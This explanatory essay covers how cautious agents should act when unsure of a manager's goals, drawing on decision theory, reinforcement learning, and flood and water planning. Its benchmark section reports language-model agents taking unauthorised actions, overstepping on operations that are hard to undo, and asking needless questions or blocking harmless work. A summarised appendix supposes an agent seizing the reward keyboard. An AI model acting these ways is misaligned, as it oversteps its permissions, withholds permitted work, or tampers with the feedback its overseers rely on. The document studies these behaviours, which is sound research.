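Once an averaging agent can ask about the reward function, it no longer behaves like an agent certain of the mean reward function. The certain agent would give up no reward to ask, because no answer could change its choice. An agent that minimises its largest regret would give up the most, because after a correct answer it loses only the reward it gave up to ask.

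The maximin agent never asks the question. It evaluates asking by the worst answer it could get, which is G3, and under G3 it would wait anyway, so asking only lowers its worst case from 2 to 2 − c.

Maximin doesn't rule out questions in every table. The most a maximin agent would pay is

minᵢ maxₐ Vᵢ(a) − maxₐ minᵢ Vᵢ(a)

and both terms are 2 in the archive. Suppose instead that the manager wants one of two folders deleted, and the agent doesn't know which. Deleting the right folder is worth 5, deleting the wrong one −5, and waiting 0. A maximin agent would now pay up to 5 to find out, because waiting is not the best action under either goal. But if the designer adds a third goal, under which the manager wants to keep both folders, the agent goes back to paying nothing. A long list of candidate goals will usually include one like this. A purely pessimistic agent may then leave the archive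 alone indefinitely, even with the manager sitting in the next room.

Answers are also worth less when they may be wrong. Suppose the agent asks only whether G3 is the manager's goal, and she answers carelessly one time in ten. The averaging agent would give up at most 0.78 for her answer, and the minimax-regret agent would give up at most 1.8 if it counts expected regret. After a "yes", the averaging agent gives G3 a probability of only one half, so it chooses "hedge" over "wait".

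### A pessimist with a mentor

An agent that plans for the worst case therefore needs a separate reason to ask for help. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give such a reason to an idealised agent that can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a person.

The agent is uncertain which world-model is correct. A world-model gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, given the history so far and the agent's next action. Reward is a number that the agent observes at each step, so the agent has no separate list of candidate goals. Two models can agree about every file in the archive and disagree only about the rewards for deletions. Cohen and Hutter's results apply to value learning only where somebody supplies a reward, and the archive agent doesn't get one after each deletion.

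At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It takes the likeliest world-models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a share β.
2. It finds the plan whose lowest expected reward over those models is highest. This lowest reward is the plan's pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world.
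4. If the result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own plan.

The random draw in step 3 comes from the agent's full set of beliefs, so the agent may ask for help because of an optimistic model that maximin would ignore.

In the archive example, we can treat the three goals as world-models and rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. "Wait" is then worth 0.6 under every goal, and "hedge" is worth 0.85, 0.75 and 0.55. With β at 95%, the agent considers all three goals and plans to wait. With β at 80%, it ignores G3 and plans "bold". If the agent is sure that the manager would choose "hedge", and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, it defers to her about 10% of the time with the higher β and only about 1.5% of the time with the lower.

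#### What the agent is guaranteed to do

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's own policy earns at least as much reward as the mentor's would, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero. They also prove that if β is high enough, the agent will probably never be the one to cause an event that has not happened before, even if the designer cannot describe that event.

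The first result compares the agent with the mentor starting from the agent's current situation. If an early mistake has ruined the archive, the mentor would also do badly from that point, so the result offers no protection against such mistakes.

The protection comes from the third result. For any event that has not yet happened, imagine a "doomed twin" of the true world-model, which makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen can count against the twin, so the twin's probability stays at a fixed fraction of the true model's. If β is high enough to include the twin, any plan that causes the event at the next step has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then finds another plan or defers. The probability that it ever causes the event for the first time is at most

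(1 − β) / w

where w is the probability that the agent gave the doomed twin at the start.

This protection disappears once there is a precedent. If the manager has ever deleted the only copy of a document, deleting an only copy is no longer unprecedented. Deleting a box of old letters may still be unprecedented, but the twin for a more specific event usually has a lower starting probability, so the agent needs a higher β to take it into account.

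In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much as tails. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however high β is, so it does not simply imitate the mentor.

In an informal appendix, Cohen and Hutter discuss a case closer to value learning. An agent's past rewards may fit two explanations: reward is whatever number somebody types at a certain keyboard, or it is how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to learn which explanation is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both explanations would expect little reward from seizing it, because that would not satisfy the operators. They offer this as a motivation for pessimism and say they haven't settled the matter.

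#### Can it be both safe and useful?

The proofs require the true world-model and the mentor's true policy to be among those the agent considers, the same requirement that caused trouble for lists of candidate goals. Cohen and Hutter can meet it by including every model that a computer could in principle run, but the calculation is then impossible to carry out. They also assume that real rewards never fall below some positive amount. The results about the mentor hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to approach it.

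Another objection is that a safe value of β may make the agent defer to the mentor all the time. Suppose the doomed twin for some disaster starts with a probability of one in a million. To keep the chance of the disaster below 1%, the bound requires β to be at least 99.999999%. At that level the agent also considers many other models that predict low reward. If one of them predicts zero reward for every action, the agent always defers.

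One reply is that deferring must eventually fade for any β below 100%, but this could take longer than anyone will run the agent. Cohen and Hutter also suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the true model becomes much more probable. This makes the twin more probable too, but its probability never exceeds a fixed fraction of the true model's, and that fraction may be tiny if the event is complicated.

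Their other reply is that people often overlook patterns that are 99% certain to be real, so a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit them and outperform its mentor. That is plausible, but it only supports a β of 99%. The safety bound may require a much higher β, and the argument gives little reason to expect useful behaviour at that level.

### Choosing which question to ask

The manager won't answer unlimited questions, so an agent that asks has to choose its questions well. The table below compares three yes-or-no questions about the archive. The second column shows, in bits, how much each answer reduces the agent's uncertainty about the goal. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

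| Question | Information | Most an averaging agent would pay | Most a minimax-regret agent would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it G1? | 0.97 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Is it G2? | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| Is it G3? | 0.47 | 1.2 | 3 |

Asking whether the goal is G3 is the most valuable question, although it provides the least information. "Bold" is the best action under both G1 and G2, so the agent doesn't need to distinguish between them. Asking whether the goal is G2 provides nearly twice as much information, but the averaging agent would choose "bold" after either answer. The minimax-regret agent would switch to "bold" after a "yes" but keep "hedge" after a "no", so its largest regret would not fall.

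In Liampas's method, a robot offers a person several reward functions, and for each environment in a batch, the person picks the one that produces the best behaviour. The robot offers the set for which it expects the answers to reduce its uncertainty most. This helps a robot that must later act in environments nobody has listed, where any part of the reward function may matter, but it is wasteful when the robot faces one known decision.

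Regan and Boutilier's agent chooses questions to reduce regret. It asks whether the reward for a particular action in a particular state is at least some number. A person who finds numbers difficult can answer by choosing between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble. To decide which reward to ask about, the agent scores each one by multiplying the width of its possible range by how often the action occurs in the agent's current plan or in the imaginary adversary's rival plan, whichever is larger. It asks whether the highest-scoring reward is at least the midpoint of its range, so either answer halves the range.

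In the archive, suppose "bold" could be worth anywhere from −10 to 10 and "hedge" anywhere from 1 to 7, independently, while "wait" is worth exactly 2. The minimax-regret choice is "wait". Its largest regret is 8, which occurs if "bold" is worth 10. The agent therefore asks whether "bold" is worth at least 0. If the manager says no, it switches to "hedge" and its largest regret falls to 1. If she says yes, it chooses "bold", with a largest regret of 7, and asks another question.

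If the choices also include a wasteful "overwrite" option, with a value between −100 and 2, an agent that always halves the widest range will ask three questions about it before asking about "bold". Regan and Boutilier's agent asks none about overwriting, because neither its own plan nor the rival plan includes it.

Their experiments on random problems showed the same difference. Halving the widest range reduced the total width of the ranges to 15.6% of the original, whereas the regret-based questions left 67.8% but still eliminated the regret. The agent had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and needed the rest to prove it was good. The agent can use regret to decide when to stop asking as well as what to ask, since it can stop as soon as its largest regret is small enough to accept. However, the simulated person always answered correctly, and Regan and Boutilier left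 mistaken answers to later work.

Other researchers apply the idea to side effects. According to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Zhang and colleagues proposed a minimax-regret method in 2018 for an agent that may change only some features of its surroundings and can ask about the others. The survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes such a method. If the agent can't complete its task without changing features it is unsure about, it uses regret to select a few of them and asks a person whether it may change them. If it still can't avoid harmful side effects, it stops. An archive agent could similarly delete duplicates freely and ask about individual folders only when the duplicates don't free enough space.

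### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

Nobody can tell flood planners how fast the sea will rise. They usually plan a branching sequence of actions in advance, called an adaptive pathway, and use later evidence to decide when to take each action and which branch to follow. They call the measurements they watch signposts, and the readings at which they must act trigger points.

A leading example is Thames Estuary 2100, a plan for the estuary that helps protect London from flooding. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published it in 2012. London's defences include the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river that closes when a storm or a very high tide would otherwise overtop the walls upstream. The agency's later review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), describes the plan as the first British strategy to make recommendations for a range of possible climates.

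The agency's current guidance, *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, gives these deadlines:

| By | Step |
|---|---|
| 2040 | raise the walls downstream of the barrier by about 30–60 cm, and choose between upgrading the barrier and building a new one |
| 2050 | raise some walls upstream by about 50 cm, and secure land for a new barrier |
| 2070 | have the chosen option working, and raise the downstream walls again |
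| 2090 | raise some upstream walls by up to another 50 cm |
| 2120 | have a barrier with locks and a second set of gates |

If the sea rises faster than expected, the deadlines come sooner but the required heights stay the same. The planners can therefore agree on how high to build without agreeing on a forecast, and use new measurements to decide when to build.

The earlier steps also delay the need for the later ones. As the sea rises, the barrier has to close more often, which leaves less time for maintenance and makes the barrier less reliable. Higher walls upstream would let larger tides pass safely, so the barrier could stay open more often and last longer.

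Keeping several options open has drawbacks, just as asking a question does. The agency originally favoured two options, upgrading the existing barrier or building one further downstream at Long Reach. Its first full review found that the options were much closer in costs and benefits, according to *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, so it kept all of them. Until it chooses, it needs rights to land for every option, in an estuary where land is in great demand.

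#### When the trigger moves

A trigger point has to leave enough time to plan and build the new defence. If a barrier must work by 2070 and takes 30 years to plan and build, planners have to decide on it by 2040.

Monitoring has already led the Environment Agency to bring some of these dates forward. The decision on the barrier moved from 2050 to 2040, and the deadline for the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050. An official *Case study* attributes the earlier deadline for the walls partly to a simulation of future closures, which combined rising seas with tidal cycles, storm surges and possible changes in river flow.

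The dates may have to move again. According to The Greenwich Wire (2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that senior officials now think London may need a replacement barrier between 2050 and 2060, and that building one could take up to 30 years. If it takes the full 30 years, a barrier for 2060 requires a decision by 2030, and one for 2050 should have been started in 2020. The agency has said only that it is assessing its options. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, adds that some inside the agency doubt whether it can raise the upstream walls as planned, because so many landowners would have to take part. If too few do, the barrier will have to close more often and will need replacing even sooner.

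Signposts can also mislead. The barrier has closed a little over 221 times since 1982, and 50 of those closures came in the winter of 2013–14. A trigger based on one year's closures could have set off a multibillion-pound project because of one stormy winter. Averaging over many years gives fewer false alarms but delays the decision, which may leave too little time for construction.

### Who can learn in time

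The archive agent could plan a pathway too, deleting duplicates at once, moving large old files to a holding folder, and permanently deleting those files only after the manager replies. If the disk fills by one percentage point a day and she may take four days to reply, the agent has to ask before the disk is 96% full. The Thames dates are a reason to leave a generous margin, since a response can be needed sooner, and take longer, than expected.

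The agent can get its evidence much faster than planners can. But the manager may tire of its questions, whereas planners get evidence such as tide gauge readings without having to ask. Her silence is also poor evidence. If she never opens the holding folder, she may not want the files, or she may not know that they have moved.

Planners are also learning about the sea rather than about values. They can use its height to predict when the present walls will fail, but not to decide whether marshes, shipping or house prices should count for more. The agency's choice between sites will still involve disagreements about values that signposts can't settle.

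The most important factor is whether the agent must take an irreversible step before it gets evidence about the true goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* examines this using proportional regret, the share of the attainable value that an agent loses, which does not depend on the units of each goal. When an agent must make a choice it can't undo before a person tells it the true reward function, it often can't meaningfully reduce its worst-case regret.

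Suppose the disk will fill tonight and the agent must permanently delete one of two folders. The manager needs one of them, but she won't say which until tomorrow. Whichever folder the agent deletes, it loses everything it could have saved under one of the candidate goals. Tossing a coin only halves the worst-case expected loss. The agent would do better to get a spare drive before the disk is full, much as the Environment Agency plans to secure land for barriers it may never build.

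## What conservatism costs

A conservative agent gives up value to protect the manager under goals that may not be hers. This can happen even when the protection turns out to be unnecessary, just as a spare drive costs money even if the disk never fills. A designer can measure the loss as the expected value given up, the value given up under the likeliest goal, or the gains that the agent never discovers.

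### Measuring the cost in the archive

The expected value lost is the best action's average value over the reward posterior minus the cautious action's average value. The value lost under the most likely goal, here G1, is how much the agent gives up by being cautious if its best guess was right.

| Action | Average | Lost on average | Value under G1 | Lost under G1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bold" | 6.8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
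| "hedge" | 5.8 | 1.0 (15%) | 7 | 3 (30%) |
| "wait" | 2.0 | 4.8 (71%) | 2 | 8 (80%) |

The losses under G1 are larger than the average losses because the average also includes G3, under which "hedge" and "wait" are much better than "bold". BROIL's trade-off curve shows only the average loss. A manager whose goal really is G1 experiences the larger loss and may conclude that the agent is timid, even if its choice was sensible given what it knew.

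Neither figure includes gains that the agent never discovers. Suppose the archive fills up every month for a year, and the manager's reaction to the first deletion reveals her goal. An agent that always waits learns nothing and earns 24 over the year under every goal. An agent that tries "hedge" in the first month and then takes the best action for her goal earns 117 under G1, 71 under G2 and 23 under G3, for a weighted average of 93.8.

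Choosing "bold" every month and ignoring her reactions would average 81.6 points, so 12.2 of the 69.8 points that the waiting agent gives up come from failing to learn. A maximin agent would still wait all year, because trying "hedge" once would lower its score under G3 by one point.

This calculation was possible only because the table gives the value of each action under each goal. In practice, a designer may not know what a cautious agent has missed, since nobody has tried the actions it avoids.

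### Break-even probabilities

The expected loss depends on a reward posterior that people may dispute. As in robust decision making, a designer can instead ask how probable G3 would have to be for caution to be worthwhile.

"Hedge" works like insurance against G3. If G1 stays twice as likely as G2 and G3 is not the manager's goal, "bold" averages 8.67 and "hedge" 6.33, so the premium is 2.33. If G3 is her goal, "hedge" is better by 11, which is the payout. The insurance is worth buying when the probability of G3 exceeds

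premium / (premium + payout) = 2.33 / (2.33 + 11) = 17.5%

Moving from "hedge" to "wait" loses a further 4.33 if G3 is not her goal and gains only 1 if it is. "Wait" therefore has the higher expected value only if the probability that G3 is her goal exceeds 4.33 / 5.33, or about 81%.

The designer can now judge maximin, which chose "wait", without settling on a probability for G3. The agent puts that probability at 10% and the records office at 40%. They disagree about whether "hedge" is worth what it gives up, but both estimates are far below the 81% threshold, so both should conclude that "wait" gives up too much. The split between G1 and G2 hardly matters. Even if G1 were impossible, "wait" would have the highest average only when G3 was more than 75% likely.

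For the records office, "hedge" sacrifices no expected value, since it averages 3 points more than "bold". Whether a choice is conservative or merely sensible can depend on whose probabilities one uses.

Break-even probabilities still require common units. If the values under G3 were ten times as large, the figure for "wait" would fall from 81% to 30%. Using these probabilities also means judging caution by averaging across goals, so someone who thinks no amount of disk space can make up for a lost letter would reject the comparison.

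### The price of robustness

In 2004 the operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim named this trade-off the price of robustness and proposed a way to control it. They studied linear optimisation problems in which each uncertain number lies within a known range. An older method protected against all the numbers taking their worst values at once. Bertsimas and Sim let the planner choose a number, Γ, and protect only against cases where up to Γ of them do so.

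One of their examples is a cargo with a weight limit. Each item i has an estimated weight wᵢ but may be heavier by up to dᵢ, and xᵢ is 1 if the planner loads it and 0 if not. With a weight limit of b, the load must satisfy

Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + (the Γ largest values of dᵢxᵢ, added together) ≤ b

A budget of zero ignores the uncertainty, and a budget equal to the number of items, n, gives full worst-case protection. In between, the load is certain to stay within the limit if no more than Γ items are too heavy. It will probably stay within the limit even if more are, because other items may be lighter than expected. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of exceeding the limit is at most about

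1 − Φ((Γ − 1) / √n)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. To keep this chance below 1%, the planner needs a budget of about 8 for 10 items, 34 for 200 items and 234 for 10,000. The required share of items falls because independent errors increasingly cancel out.

Bertsimas and Sim tested this on 200 items with estimated weights of 20 to 29, a total weight limit of 4,000, and a possible error of 10% in each weight.

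| Budget Γ | Chance of exceeding the limit | Value of the cargo | Value given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no useful guarantee | 5,592 | 0 |
| 36.8 | at most about 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.5% |
| 200 | zero | 5,283 | 5.5% |

The planner can therefore remove nearly all the risk for 1.5% of the value. Removing the rest costs another 4%.

An archive agent could use such a budget if its doubts about individual files were independent, for example if each file had its own small chance of being mislabelled. But uncertainty about the manager's goal produces correlated errors. If her goal is G3, the agent has undervalued every original, so the errors don't cancel and the probability guarantee fails. Only a budget large enough to cover all the originals would then protect her.

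### Pessimism in reinforcement learning

Experiments have also measured what pessimism costs, though mostly when the agent was unsure how the world works. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe an early example by Gaskett, published in 2003. He tested a worst-case learner that updates its estimate of each action by the rule

Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ · maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′) )

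where r is the reward it has just received and s′ the next state. The estimate can fall but never rise, so one unlucky slip counts against an action permanently. In a simulated world with a cliff and random movements, Gaskett found that this extreme pessimism could do more harm than good.

He proposed a compromise that replaces the value of the best next action with a mixture of the best and the worst:

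(1 − β) · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) + β · minₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

The agent plans as if, at each later step, it will make the worst possible choice with probability β. With β at 0.5, it was about as pessimistic as the worst-case learner but, unlike that learner, sometimes reached the goal.

More recent evidence comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try anything during training. Most methods penalise actions that the record covers poorly, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the resulting policy avoids them even when their true value may be high. The penalty also reduces the amount of data the designer needs. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a pessimistic agent can compete with any policy that the record covers well, whereas the corresponding guarantees without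 pessimism require good coverage of every policy.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman et al., 2025) illustrates the gains that pessimism can miss with an agent that chooses repeatedly between two levers. The agent's data cover only one lever, which gives a reward half the time. Predictions from an ensemble of reward models differ about ten times as much for the other lever. With a large enough penalty for this disagreement, the agent pulls the familiar lever forever, however good the other one is. Without the penalty, it tries the unfamiliar lever briefly and then keeps to the better one. It loses a little reward if the unfamiliar lever is worse and gains much more if it is better.

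This resembles value learning, since the models differ only in their rewards. But here the agent sees a reward after every pull, and a bad pull does no lasting damage. The archive agent gets such feedback only if the manager reacts, and it can't restore a deleted letter by choosing differently next time.

Ni and colleagues also varied the penalty in simulated robot tasks. The table below gives average scores, where 0 is roughly random behaviour and 100 is expert performance.

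| Tasks | No penalty | Penalty 0.2 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, running and hopping (D4RL, 12 datasets) | 80.1 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| The same robots, narrower data (NeoRL, 9) | 64.7 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand (3) | 42.2 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Ant-like robot in a maze (4) | 43.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The effect of conservatism depended heavily on the data. Strong penalties significantly lowered performance on six of eight low-quality datasets, which contained little good behaviour. They made little difference on datasets that mixed mediocre and expert behaviour. On one hopping dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

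These figures probably overstate how much pessimism lowers performance, because Ni and colleagues added the penalty to an agent whose other settings they had tuned without it. Among methods designed around pessimism, the best averaged 83.6 on the first group of tasks, against 80.1 for the agent without a penalty, and one scored 64.9 against 28.8 across all six maze datasets. The strength of the penalty matters at least as much as whether there is one, as it did for unfamiliar answers from language models.

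### Questions that nobody needed

A language model that is over-cautious because it is unsure what the user wants usually asks a needless question or leaves the task unfinished. Refusals of harmless requests, the best-known form of over-caution in these models, usually come from rules about harm.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 45 of them the request was ambiguous, for example because two emails matched the description of the one to forward. The models had instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous, but acted anyway in 38.8% of the runs on these tasks. On the 156 clear tasks, some models asked when they didn't need to. The table compares the models that did this most and least often.

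| Model | Needless questions on clear tasks | Clear tasks completed | Acted on ambiguous requests | Unauthorised actions, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.3% | 81.4% | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.6% | 94.2% | 40.0% | 12.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 23 more needless questions but took unauthorised actions in 14 fewer runs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the unauthorised actions do. It would be if they sent private email to strangers, but probably not if they only added comments to internal tickets.

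These are two different models, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a developer made one model more cautious. The trade-off also differs between models. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 completed almost the same share of all tasks, but GPT-5.4 took unauthorised actions in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested this more directly by forcing one model, GPT-6 Astra, to ask at least one question per task and comparing the results with ordinary runs on the same 370 cases, divided into four groups. Forced questions added 6 to 13 steps per task on average, an increase of roughly a fifth to a half. Task completion did not clearly improve in any group, and in one it fell from 58% to 47%, though that group had only 36 cases.

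The benchmark also shows how hard it is to measure the downside of a pause. One user asked for a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer, so the agent stopped without sending it. The automatic checker gave this no credit. The user, who still wanted to hire the person, rated the agent 2 out of 5, but gave 5 out of 5 to another model that also stopped before sending the offer.

Asking questions helps when the goal is unclear. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell et al., 2026) gave five agents data-science tasks with two plausible columns to predict and no indication of which one the user meant. The agents submitted predictions for the wrong column in 39% to 63% of tasks and never mentioned the ambiguity. When they could ask one question and were guaranteed a truthful answer, they recovered much of the lost performance. However, agents encouraged to ask questions also asked them on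 clear tasks, and agents discouraged from asking guessed silently on ambiguous ones. No combination of model and instructions avoided both problems.

Making agents more cautious in general is a poor remedy. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.7 going too far in one case and blocking a harmless action with an unnecessary question in another. Ji and colleagues found that coding agents overstepped most often on the live operations that were hardest to undo, where caution would help most. To reduce both mistakes and needless questions, the agents in these tests would have to get better at recognising which requests are unclear.

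### When caution is cheap

A cautious agent loses little when it has many actions of nearly equal value. If the manager needs 100 gigabytes and the archive holds 500 gigabytes of duplicates, the agent can free enough space without deleting any doubtful file. In the cargo example, if every item might be 10% heavier than estimated, the planner has to remove about 9% of the estimated weight. It can remove the items worth least for their weight, so the cargo loses only 5.5% of its value.

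A better plan can also reduce the loss. Avoiding "bold" gives up 1.0 in expected value with "hedge", but only 0.4 with "move", the plan with the spare drive. Searching for such plans may reduce the loss more than fine-tuning the decision rule.

Even under maximin, an agent tends to lose less by being cautious when it has more actions to choose from. In the earlier example with 100 candidate goals, a single useful action had only about a 0.6% chance of being acceptable under all of them. With 1,000 equally useful actions whose flaws are unrelated, the chance that at least one is acceptable rises to about 99.7%. If there is one, the agent can choose it and give up nothing by being cautious.

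But real alternatives often share the same flaw. If every large file in the archive is the only copy of something, every plan that frees much space is worse than waiting under G3, so generating more deletion plans won't help. The agent has to ask the manager, find somewhere else to put the files, or accept some risk to the originals. Otherwise it must leave the disk nearly full, which loses 80% of the attainable value if she wanted free space.

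## The record in real planning

Simulated tests leave out the people who have to accept a plan, pay for it and carry it out. Planners on the Colorado River used robust decision making (RDM) to study future shortages, and the reservoirs still fell to record lows. Australian governments ordered desalination plants during a drought, and several stood idle once it rained.

Neither result shows whether the planning was good. The archive agent could choose "hedge" for sound reasons and then learn that the manager only wanted free space, or choose "bold" and be lucky. Finding out where the planning failed is more useful. The planners may have left out the future that arrived, or set a poor threshold for success. Other people may have ignored the analysis or lacked the power to act on it.

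### The Colorado River study of 2012

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in seven American states, and Mexico also has a right to some of its water. The river carries about 16.4 million acre-feet in an average year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres), but users are legally entitled to more than that. Reservoirs that could store nearly four years of flow made the gap easier to manage. The two largest are Lake Powell and, further downstream, Lake Mead.

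The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the two lakes, examined what could happen by 2060 in its *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012). The seven states shared the cost. According to RAND's *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (2012), the work took nearly three years, and RAND's researchers helped develop the framework and describe the system's main weaknesses. That framework was RDM, so the study tested a formal method in real planning.

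The bureau's earlier long-term studies had used a single projection of demand. This one used six, together with four supply scenarios and two assumptions about how the lakes would be operated after 2026. Each supply scenario contained more than 100 sequences of river flow, so the study ran over 20,000 simulations. One of the main signs of failure was Lake Mead falling below 1,000 feet above sea level in any month. The table below shows how often this happened in the simulations between 2041 and 2060 without new measures.

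| Supply scenario | Years in which Lake Mead fell below 1,000 feet |
|---|---|
| Flows like those of the past 100 years | 7% |
| Flows like those of the past 1,250 years, as reconstructed by scientists | 9% |
| A blend of these two | 16% |
| Flows based on 112 climate projections | 44% |

The analysts then looked for the conditions behind the failures. The two most important were a drought of at least eight years and a long-term average flow below 15 million acre-feet at Lees Ferry, a measuring point between the two lakes.

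Across all the simulations, Lake Mead fell below the threshold in about 19% of years, which is the equal-weight average of the four figures in the table. But nothing about the river makes the four scenarios equally likely, and three of them assume that future flows will resemble some part of the past. Someone who trusted the climate projections should have used the 44% figure instead. Listing one candidate goal several times distorts an equal-weight average in the same way.

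#### Four ways to close the gap

The bureau invited proposals and received more than 150. It lacked the time and resources to evaluate them all, so the analysts developed about 30 representative options and combined these into four portfolios. Portfolio B favoured proven technology and reliable supply. Portfolio C favoured low energy use and little environmental harm, and included a water bank for the upstream states. Portfolio A contained every option in either B or C, and portfolio D contained only the options in both.

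The table below gives results under climate projections for 2041–2060. The last column shows how often the upstream states would fail to let 75 million acre-feet flow downstream over ten years, as an interstate agreement requires.

| Portfolio | Lake Mead below 1,000 feet | Too little water from upstream |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 18% |
| A: everything in B or C | 11% | 3% |
| B: proven and reliable | 11% | 8% |
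| C: low energy use and little harm | 17% | 4% |
| D: only what B and C share | 18% | 11% |

Portfolio D should have been the easiest to agree on, because it fitted both sets of preferences, but it gave the least protection. Portfolio A gave the most, though it generally cost more than B or D. By 2060 the portfolios would cost about $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year if flows stayed like those of the past century, and $3.6 billion to $5.8 billion under the climate projections. None of them removed the risk. Even when the analysts assumed every option in portfolio A started as soon as it was available, the overall 19% fell only to about 3%.

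An archive agent that takes only the steps that serve every candidate goal is like portfolio D. It would delete the duplicates and stop. Nobody would object to that, but it might free too little space.

The study did not select a portfolio. It described itself as "a call to action" and left the decisions to later negotiations.

#### What the reservoirs did next

By June 2026 the Colorado River was in its worst water year on record, according to *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River* (Myskow, 2026). Lake Mead fell to a record low that summer, and Lake Powell followed on 15 August (Associated Press, *Lake Powell follows Mead to a new record low*, 2026). The U.S. Department of the Interior (2026) reported in *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* that, together, the two lakes had not held so little water since Lake Powell began filling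 in 1963. At the end of September, Lake Powell was 28 feet above the lowest level at which its dam can generate electricity, according to *Shrinking Lake Powell and Lake Mead Water Levels Spark New Record* (Trapnell, 2026).

The system has failed by some of the study's own thresholds but not others. At the end of September, Lake Mead stood at 1,038 feet, above the study's threshold of 1,000 feet for water deliveries but below its thresholds of 1,050 feet for electricity and 1,080 feet for shoreline recreation. Missing the electricity threshold means that Hoover Dam, which holds back the lake, generates less power. It would not have to stop generating until the lake fell another 88 feet.

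The set of futures doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since the 2012 simulations included long droughts and a drying climate, and the analysts had named both as causes of failure. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) nevertheless calls the drought's severity and length unexpected. Some people did respond to the danger, and drought contingency plans followed in 2019.

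It is also hard to say how much higher the lakes would be if the states had adopted one of the portfolios in 2012. The study estimated that ocean desalination would take 15 to 30 years, so only quicker measures, such as saving water on farms and in cities, could have made much difference by 2026.

### The rules for after 2026

The main agreements on operating the two lakes expire at the end of 2026, and the Bureau of Reclamation formally began work on replacements in June 2023. It again planned for deep uncertainty. In a technical appendix to its draft, the bureau explains that its analysis used no probabilities because scientists do not agree on how likely each future flow is. According to ENR's *Reclamation Draft EIS Maps Post-2026 Operations for Colorado River Dams*, the bureau compared the alternatives by how often the reservoirs stayed above set levels.

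In comments published by Audubon (2026), conservation groups praised the draft for no longer assuming that the river will soon recover. The bureau had also gathered ideas from states, tribes and others for two and a half years and evaluated six alternatives.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026) reports that the states reached no consensus on long-term rules after four years of talks, so the government proposed a framework for writing rules in stages between 2027 and 2036. It adopted the framework on 21 August 2026. The first rules cover only 2027 and 2028, according to the Bureau's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*.

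Snider (2026), in *Interior advances Colorado River plan with ‘draconian’ cuts for Arizona*, describes the government's approach to the Colorado River as cautious but likely to provoke a legal fight. In October, Arizona joined a lawsuit against the federal plan, alleging that the cuts would devastate its economy (Myskow, 2026, *Arizona Joins Lawsuit Challenging the Federal Government’s Plan for the Colorado River*). By 6 November, the federal government had asked for more time to respond (Klepp, 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*).

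The Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026), a collection published in December by independent researchers, says that the river's governance system "has collapsed" and that courts are taking over from negotiation between the states.

This failure is mostly institutional. An RDM study can show that a plan fails if the river shrinks, but not which state should give up water. Kalra and colleagues hoped people could agree on a decision without agreeing on assumptions, but on the Colorado, people could accept the whole analysis and still reject every alternative that put the losses on them.

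For an agent with several candidate goals, the lesson is to check whether any action is good enough under all of them before arguing about the decision rule. If the archive agent requires a value of at least 5 under G1, G2 and G3, then "bold", "hedge", "wait" and "move" (the plan with the spare drive) all fail. Simulating more cases would not help. Somebody has to lower a threshold or find a new option, and the designer should settle in advance who that is and what the agent does in the meantime. As with the government's two-year rules, the agent could make a short commitment, such as putting doubtful files in a holding folder for two weeks instead of making a final decision about them.

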